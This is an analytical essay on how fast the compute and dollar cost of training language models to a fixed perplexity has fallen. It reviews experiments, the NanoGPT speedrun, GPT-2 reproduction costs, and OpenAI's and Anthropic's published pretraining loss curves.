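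Whitfill compares values of b to judge which case is more realistic. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a b of about 0.37, but he infers a value of about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' fit. If selection explains the entire difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and methods would improve by only 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

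One such reason, according to Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Leaving out the floor, E, could be another. If the loss were 3.0, the floor 1.7 and the true exponent 0.37, an equation without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.16, because only 1.3 of the loss can shrink. But it would also underestimate the yearly improvement by the same proportion, so the estimated halving time would hardly change. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 may therefore have no effect on the estimated rate of progress.

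Ho and colleagues give little weight to this explanation because adding a floor to their equation barely changed the exponents. But their best estimate of the floor for WikiText-103 was zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every word of a Wikipedia article. The estimate shows that their data can't locate the floor, so the test doesn't rule out the explanation.

A ninefold error would put the true halving time at six years, which also fits badly with the direct comparisons. These rest on few models, but they gave halving times of 12 and 17 months without using b. Selection could still have made the eight-month estimate too short by a smaller factor. Anson Ho accepts the general criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he calls the assumption of equal methods clearly false and Whitfill's argument potentially devastating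 for his own estimate.

Ho also surveys other estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year including their margins of error. His best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so it doesn't revise the eight-month halving time, which corresponds to 2.8-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) similarly holds a capability score fixed instead of perplexity, and estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. These faster rates may be right for capability, but they don't show that the compute needed for a fixed perplexity fell as fast.

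### From compute to dollars

The cost in dollars also depends on the price of compute, which includes chips and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). Growth was somewhat slower from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years in that period, or grew about 40% a year, for the chips that machine-learning researchers typically used.

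The savings from methods and chips multiply. With a halving time of eight months and chips improving by 49% a year, the cost of a fixed perplexity falls by a factor of 2.8 × 1.49 = 4.2 each year. The table applies this rate, and the rates for other halving times, to a model that costs $1 million to train today.

| Halving time of compute | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
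| 2 months (fast end of the interval) | $10,500 | $1.15 |
| 8 months (headline estimate) | $237,000 | $13,400 |
| 22 months (slow end of the interval) | $460,000 | $97,000 |
| 6 years (Whitfill's ninefold correction) | $598,000 | $214,000 |

At the older rate of 1.4-fold a year for chips, the headline estimate gives about $250,000 after one year and $16,000 after three. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about methods. The fast end of the interval implies that a million-dollar training run would cost about a dollar in three years, which is implausible and a good reason to doubt that end. In the last row, cheaper chips account for more of the saving than better methods.

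These calculations combine a rate of progress in methods up to 2023 with chip prices since 2023, so they assume that methods have kept improving at the same pace. Chip performance per dollar has risen unevenly. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures also use each chip's theoretical maximum speed, which training runs don't reach.

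Better use of the same hardware can cut costs further. Hernandez and Brown give an example from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a network called ResNet-50 had fallen tenfold. Entrants in a public competition cut the cost of doing so from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. They used better methods and kept their chips busier, and cloud computing also became cheaper.

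GPT-2 provides a rare comparison of language-model training costs in actual dollars. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a slightly better score in three hours for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If it had fallen fourfold a year, as the eight-month halving time and the older chip trend together imply, it would have been under $3.

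Removing the effect of cheaper hardware gives a rough halving time for compute. If hardware became 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, the remaining 56-fold saving corresponds to a halving time of about 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes only about a sixfold saving to hardware, which would shorten the halving time to about 13 months. Both figures fall between the two halving times from Ho and colleagues' direct perplexity comparisons.

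Karpathy's GPT-2 comparison matched an average score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, not a fixed perplexity. He also trained his model on carefully selected educational text, which probably helps more on such tests than in predicting ordinary web pages, so a comparison at fixed perplexity might show a smaller saving. On the other hand, this was only one attempt, and someone else may be able to match GPT-2 for less. His figures cover the cost of training, which can fall at a different rate from the price users pay to run a model.

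## Where do the savings come from, and will they continue?

Ho and colleagues based their eight-month estimate on published models, which usually differ in many ways at once. To find out which methods saved the compute, researchers have to retrain models with and without each improvement. The results also help with forecasting, because a steady stream of small improvements is easier to extrapolate than one or two large ones.

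### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and put older parts back one at a time. They varied five things:

- the activation function, which is the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range
- the positional encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text
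- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the model are as training goes on
- the optimiser, which is the procedure for calculating those adjustments

Most of the newer parts each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. The researchers also found that the complete modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a common type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and experiments on single changes overstate their combined effect.

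Some improvements were too hard to test in this set-up, so the researchers took estimates from other work. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them brings the total gain to about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

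### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to model size. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the transformer's removable loss by 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%, so the transformer's advantage widens as models grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

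A transformer with its newer parts replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, so the newer parts save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

The researchers identify one other saving that grows with scale. An influential 2020 scaling law led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little data. A 2022 correction, Chinchilla, showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older law wasted little compute on small models, but the waste grew as compute budgets rose.

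An extrapolation to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP shows the switch from LSTMs to transformers reducing the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods might reduce the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

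The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Anson Ho objects that the experiments were up to 100,000 times smaller than the models they are meant to explain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also say better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size by 2023.

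### Exponential against one baseline, zero against another

If savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using the same method but ten times the compute of the year before. Suppose also that the model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and that its advantage over an LSTM doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

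| Year | Compute used | Compute an LSTM would need | Compute an ordinary transformer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 200 times as much | twice as much |
| 2 | 10²¹ FLOP | 400 times as much | twice as much |
| 3 | 10²² FLOP | 800 times as much | twice as much |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against the LSTM, but it doesn't improve after the first year when measured against the ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with their own estimates and find improvements of 63% a year against the LSTM and none against the transformer.

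Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the transformer is useful to someone who wants to match the first year's model with less compute. Matching that model in year three still takes 10²⁰ FLOP. The growing advantage over LSTMs comes entirely from the developer's rising budget. If a study estimates progress by date from models whose compute also rises over time, this growing advantage can look like a stream of new discoveries.

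### Better models or better data?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected a published recipe for training a model and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model.

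They couldn't compare these models by their loss on one fixed text, because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data. So they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than loss, so they trained some models several times to reduce the noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of roughly 44 times over six years. At that rate, the compute needed halved about every 13 months. With the data held fixed, each halving would have taken a little over three years.

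Patel and Han give three reasons the results could differ for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger dataset even if much of it is poor. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same text repeatedly, which works less well than using fresh text. Finally, many advances in model design matter because they keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to have those problems, so it shows almost no benefit from these advances.

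In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's team questions how much of the data gain comes from better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, with under 30 billion tokens of educational web text instead of about 100 billion. Part of that saving came from not repeating the text. The team guesses that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, was worth a factor of two to four.

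### A race to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to measuring the cost of a fixed perplexity directly. Contestants race to train a model to a loss of 3.28, or a perplexity of about 27, on a set of web text called FineWeb (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same stream of training text, so cheaper hardware and better data can't explain a faster time.

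| Date | Record | Speed-up since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 2,700 seconds | – |
| January 2025 | 176 seconds | 15-fold |
| July 2025 | 174 seconds | almost none |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 2-fold |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 1.1-fold |
| October 2026, old record | 39.9 seconds | 1.9-fold |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 6-fold |

Progress was so fast in the first eight months largely because contestants were catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. Of the first 20 records, only one introduced an invention, an optimiser called Muon that cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Later, a third of the records introduced one. Contestants first changed the model's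 architecture, then the way it connects distant words, and later the optimiser and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

The NanoGPT speedrun record kept improving after progress had appeared to stop by early 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. One reader commented on the post that progress had seemed saturated. An S-curve fitted during the lull would have put the maximum speed at about 15 times the starting point, but the record is now 400 times faster than the start.

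The lull may have had more to do with how many people were working on the contest than with a shortage of ideas. In July, METR (2026) used interviews with two prolific contestants to estimate that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, worth $2,400. At that price, halving the training time costs around $170,000. The effort per successful contribution and the average speed-up had both stayed roughly stable since January 2025, although METR had expected improvements to become harder to find. The estimate is rough, but it gives no sign of diminishing returns.

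Progress then sped up. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June, and by late October the time had almost halved again. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then cut it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The method gives the model hints based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). Looking up common runs is one of the oldest ways to predict text, and it probably helps a small model more than a large one that has already learned them.

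It is unclear how much of this progress carries over to large models, though developers have used Muon in much bigger systems, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In October 2024, Jordan and colleagues scaled up the speedrun's methods from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with around 3.5-fold on the small model at the time. They expect some of the tricks to fail at larger sizes.

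### What GPT-2 costs now

Karpathy's $73 copy of GPT-2, which Willison reported, was the first entry in another public contest, which is scored on the same 22 tests and lets contestants change the data. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows the training time on eight H100 chips falling from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 1.80 hours on 9 March. Less precise arithmetic and larger batches of text cut the time to 2.76 hours. Switching to a new dataset, ClimbMix, then cut it to 2.02 hours, the largest single gain. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. AI agents working on their own found the remaining savings.

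At the January run's hourly price, the March run cost about $43, a thousandth of what OpenAI spent in 2019.

The reasons for the fall have changed. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, up to then, cheaper hardware had cut the cost by a factor of about 11, and needing less compute had cut it by another factor of 3, mostly through better use of data. That leaves a factor of a little over two for software that kept the chips busier. Since 2024, the cost has fallen roughly another 15-fold on the same type of chip. Rental prices have changed little, so nearly all of that drop came from better methods and data.

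The cost therefore fell by a factor of a little over two each year until 2024, and by a factor of at least three each year since. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 run matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag and the later runs matched it on the wider set of tests. The cost may also have fallen faster partly because more people were trying to reduce it. Before these contests began, few researchers had a reason to look for the cheapest way to train a model from 2019.

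### One-off gains and mixed-up rates

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in early 2026 that people quote three different rates of algorithmic progress as if they confirmed one another. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months for training to a fixed perplexity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the gains in training at about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of about six months. The third rate, a halving time of seven and a half months, is for the cost of running a finished model, and Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects developers training small models to imitate ever better large ones.

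Byrnes accepts Gundlach and colleagues' explanation of the eight-month figure. He thinks developers switched to the transformer once, and its advantage over the abandoned older design kept growing as they scaled up. He guesses that the core learning methods have otherwise improved about tenfold since 2018. Savings from running the hardware better are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Amodei's rate of fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

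Defenders of the faster rates replied that Amodei had described the current rate rather than a seven-year average. Byrnes changed his wording but still thinks Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold. Another critic objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others. One of the study's authors answered that most of those came after 2023, when the study period ends.

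The speedrun partly supports the critics even within that period. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calculates that the methods Gundlach's team tested should have saved a factor of 2.85 between 2019 and 2023, whereas extrapolating from the speedrun gives 6.77. According to the follow-up, tricks that work only on small models explain some of the difference, but the team probably also missed some innovations.

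Others defended Ho and colleagues' approach. The dataset includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and sizes, so a fit can in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. In practice, compute and date are so closely correlated that the result is very noisy.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Several readers thought Amodei obviously meant to include better training data, which developers select with algorithms. Counting better data makes a fast rate of algorithmic progress more believable when it is measured by benchmark scores. It makes less difference when progress is measured by the cost of reaching a fixed perplexity, because better data lowers the loss on a particular text only slightly unless the data resembles that text.

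Byrnes makes a good case that the eight-month figure doesn't measure the pace of new discoveries, but his estimate of the remaining savings looks low for small models. The speedrun began with a transformer, and contestants had made training 68 times faster even before Brunborg's record.

### Is the cost curve flattening?

Experiments and contests generally show slower rates than Ho and colleagues found. The table leaves out the effect of cheaper chips, and its speedrun figure covers only the records up to early 2026.

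| Estimate | Period | Yearly saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fixed perplexity | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| The same method, models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Patel and Han, models and data | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 17 months |
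| Cost of GPT-2, 11-fold hardware gain removed | 2019–2026 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |

None of these series shows a lasting slowdown, and progress at a slower constant rate would still be exponential. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen faster since 2024 than before, and the speedrun record fell further in 2026 than in 2025. But progress is much less regular than a constant halving time suggests. Counting Brunborg's record would raise the speedrun's average rate of improvement since 2019 from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, if training time is still a good guide to compute.

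Both contests will eventually stop being informative. With runs down to 6.7 seconds, fixed overheads such as loading data take up a growing share of the time, so the speedrun could level off even if methods keep improving. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* predicts an eventual plateau, but suggests efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude if contestants can make larger changes to the design.

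Savings from better data are less certain to continue. Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, and that nobody is producing another internet's worth. If text written by AI models is a poor substitute, the largest source of savings in their experiments would run out. They have no particular reason to expect this, but they didn't test it.

Continued savings for the largest models may depend on continued growth in compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, so it would slow if compute budgets stopped growing. New methods that help only very large models would also be harder to find, because they can look useless in small experiments.

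## What do the labs' own perplexity records show?

Estimates of the falling cost of a fixed perplexity come from published models, contests and small experiments, because the largest developers rarely disclose how well their own models predict text. Two of them did so in late 2026, prompted by a proposal from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits to loss and not pass them until they are better at monitoring their models. On 22 November, Pachocki published the loss of 13 of OpenAI's base models (models as they are after pretraining). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with a curve for his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

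OpenAI measured every model on the same text, internal code that it had kept out of training. The table gives the values and labels from OpenAI's chart, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported them in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

| Date | Model | Loss | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | does better if it thinks before answering |
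| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | cybersecurity expert |
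| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | unnamed internal model | 0.732 | |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Which abilities appeared at which loss

Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills soon go out of date, while loss has remained informative across generations of models. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), he associates a loss of about 0.99 with the fluent conversation that made the first ChatGPT possible. At about 0.91, models began to benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him as saying that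 losses below 0.8 brought "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

Once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems suddenly began appearing one after another in a single thread on the company's chat system. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them yet.

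OpenAI matched these abilities to loss levels only after the abilities had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted the loss level at which each ability would appear, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The levels are also imprecise. OpenAI's chart puts cybersecurity expertise at 0.828, but Pachocki's text puts it below 0.8. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 a year before OpenAI's first "useful programmer" reached 0.871. That difference of 0.005 is unlikely to explain why only the later model got the label.

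### How much faster did loss fall in 2026?

In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

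The range is wide partly because loss didn't fall at a steady rate before the break. It fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.025 in the 33 months to GPT-5.2. In the next 11 months it fell by 0.127. The recent pace is about 15 times that of the slow period, which also needs explaining, but only about twice that of the year before GPT-4.

Part of it could come from how OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have about 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the progress between the two models would be much larger than it looks. However, the tokeniser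 change happened in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Random noise alone is unlikely to produce the break, because every model was tested on the same text and each of the last six public values is lower than the one before. A gradual change in the training data is a more plausible cause. Raschka says developers still have to work out what share of the training mix should be code, and a larger share would lower the loss on a code test even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with models trained and tested on Wikipedia.

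Testing on more kinds of text would help to settle this. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that developers usually report perplexity on one body of text, even though it mixes several kinds of language. Their benchmark measures perplexity on 546 kinds separately. If OpenAI's loss had also fallen below its earlier trend on medical articles and legal documents, a change in the amount of code could not be the main cause.

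### A steeper curve doesn't mean cheaper training

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Both raise effective compute C in the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), and the same increase in C gives the same loss either way. Calculating how much effective compute grew between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra requires the exponent α and the floor E for OpenAI's code. Nobody outside the company knows α, and KIberblick lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits.

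The table is calculated with an α of 0.15 and three different values for the floor. Its last column shows what would be required to continue at METR's post-break pace for another year, lowering the loss from 0.761 to 0.605.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Growth needed for another year at 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.50 | 14-fold | 430-fold |
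| 0.65 | 160-fold | impossible |

With a floor of 0.50, the 14-fold increase in effective compute could have come from more physical compute, better methods, or both, and the published losses fit each case equally well. If it all came from physical compute, matching GPT-5.2 would still take as much compute as before. If it all came from better methods, the compute needed to match GPT-5.2 halved about every three months. If methods instead halved the compute needed every eight months, the rate estimated from public data, they would account for a factor of 2.6, and OpenAI would have needed 5.4 times as much physical compute for the rest.

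The last column also shows why a straight line on a loss chart can't continue for long. The loss curve could flatten even while effective compute was still growing exponentially.

Training may have become cheaper between 2023 and 2025 even though loss hardly moved. At an eight-month halving time, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen 17-fold in the 33 months before GPT-5.2. With a loss floor of 0.50 and the same compute as GPT-4, OpenAI would have reached a loss of about 0.77 by then, far below the 0.888 it reported. Methods may have improved more slowly on this kind of text. OpenAI may also have used the savings to train smaller models on more text, which takes more training compute for a given loss but makes the models cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier developers now train on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training cost mattered.

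Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. More compute would explain the drop in perplexity if GPT-6.2 Astra lay on the same curve as GPT-4, while better methods or data would explain the difference if it lay well below that curve.

Even that chart wouldn't cleanly separate the gains from better methods from the gains from scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. A developer who adopts such a method while scaling up gets a gain that neither step would have produced alone. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train models of several sizes with its 2023 methods and extend their scaling law to its 2026 budget. It may have done so internally, since developers run such comparisons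 to decide what to build.

### The catch-up explanation

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods its researchers had accumulated, and used its increased computing capacity. The five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra were enough time for further training, because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and several could overlap.

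gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. That seems right as a starting point. It explains both the slow years and the fast one without assuming that the underlying rate of progress changed. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.048 a year, which is still slower than the 0.073 of the year before GPT-4.

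日本時事新聞 reports that Pachocki, in a footnote, attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation, although he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's pretraining staff also said that people came up with all the ideas the staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. More than four-fifths of the drop since GPT-5.2 had already happened by the time of that model. AI may still have sped up the coding and the experiments.

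Anthropic's loss curve is the best check on whether OpenAI's slow years were peculiar to OpenAI. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A general limit on pretraining should have slowed both companies, so Anthropic's continued progress fits better with a problem inside OpenAI. But the faster fall at both companies in 2026 suggests that OpenAI catching up may not fully explain the change. One possible reason is that both companies got more compute at about the same time.

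A similar pattern appears in capability scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) reports that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then continued at a steady new pace. A chart that shows only the leading company at each point can make two separate speedups look like continuous acceleration. If loss behaves the same way, OpenAI's break is a single event, though the new pace could last.

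If the catch-up explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stock of ideas and spare compute. Outsiders can test this if OpenAI keeps publishing. At METR's post-break pace, OpenAI would take about two and a half months to reduce loss from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70. It would take eight months at the average pace since GPT-3.5 and almost a year and a half at the pre-break pace. The internal model shows no slowdown yet, but gw's account allows for several training runs in quick succession.

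### What loss leaves out

The research supporting loss as a measure of capability predates reasoning models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well language models compress text with their benchmark scores and found a roughly linear relationship. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

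His main objection is that it misses reinforcement learning, which at large scale has greatly improved capability while leaving loss almost unchanged. The clearest example is GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, although their pretraining losses were about the same. A 22-point gap on the ECI multiplies the ratio of marks won to marks lost by about 6 on WeirdML and about 100 on ARC-AGI.

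Over about a year and a half, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.016, while its capability score rose from 127 to 152 (Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2). Epoch AI found that capability growth sped up during those years. Loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend.

In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. Benchmark scores depend on both, because models can usually write as much as they need, but loss measures only prediction. If OpenAI improved mainly the use of output tokens until 2025 and mainly prediction in 2026, capability could have risen steadily throughout. Kinniment,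 Shetty and Goodrich present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Some of OpenAI's own research fits this hypothesis. According to 日本時事新聞, a November report found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Better prediction would then let a model do more within each token, and reinforcement learning would train it to do more with a long series of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's steady capability trend would also be an example of what Ge and colleagues described, in which one source of progress takes over as another slows.

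It is less clear how much the recent fall in loss improved capability. If the ECI stayed on its old trend while loss fell several times faster, either the gains from reinforcement learning slowed in 2026 or a given drop in loss now adds fewer points. Slower gains from reinforcement learning would suggest that reasoning is approaching the flat part of its own curve, while fewer points per drop in loss would suggest that pretraining has diminishing returns. But the ECI may be too noisy to show a break that is less than a year old, and models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks.

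Comparing developers by loss is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models on different texts. Techkoll reports that METR warned against comparing the two series directly. The loss values don't show which company has the better base model, though a reader can still compare when each curve bends.

Kaplan adds that loss is easy to game once it becomes a target. If there were an upper limit on progress, a developer would want its loss to look high, and could leave text that resembles the test out of the training data. It could also stop pretraining at the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. These incentives didn't exist when OpenAI trained the models on its chart, so they are a reason to distrust future curves more than this one.

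### Had pretraining reached a plateau?

In 2024 and 2025, many people argued that pretraining had stopped producing gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", with companies turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's figures show that this fairly described the models it was releasing. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from them that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

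GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was already evidence that scaling up still lowered loss. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a bigger improvement than OpenAI's other releases made in the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI nevertheless went back to base models with higher loss for its next releases. A likely reason is that larger models cost more to run, and reinforcement learning was improving smaller ones quickly.

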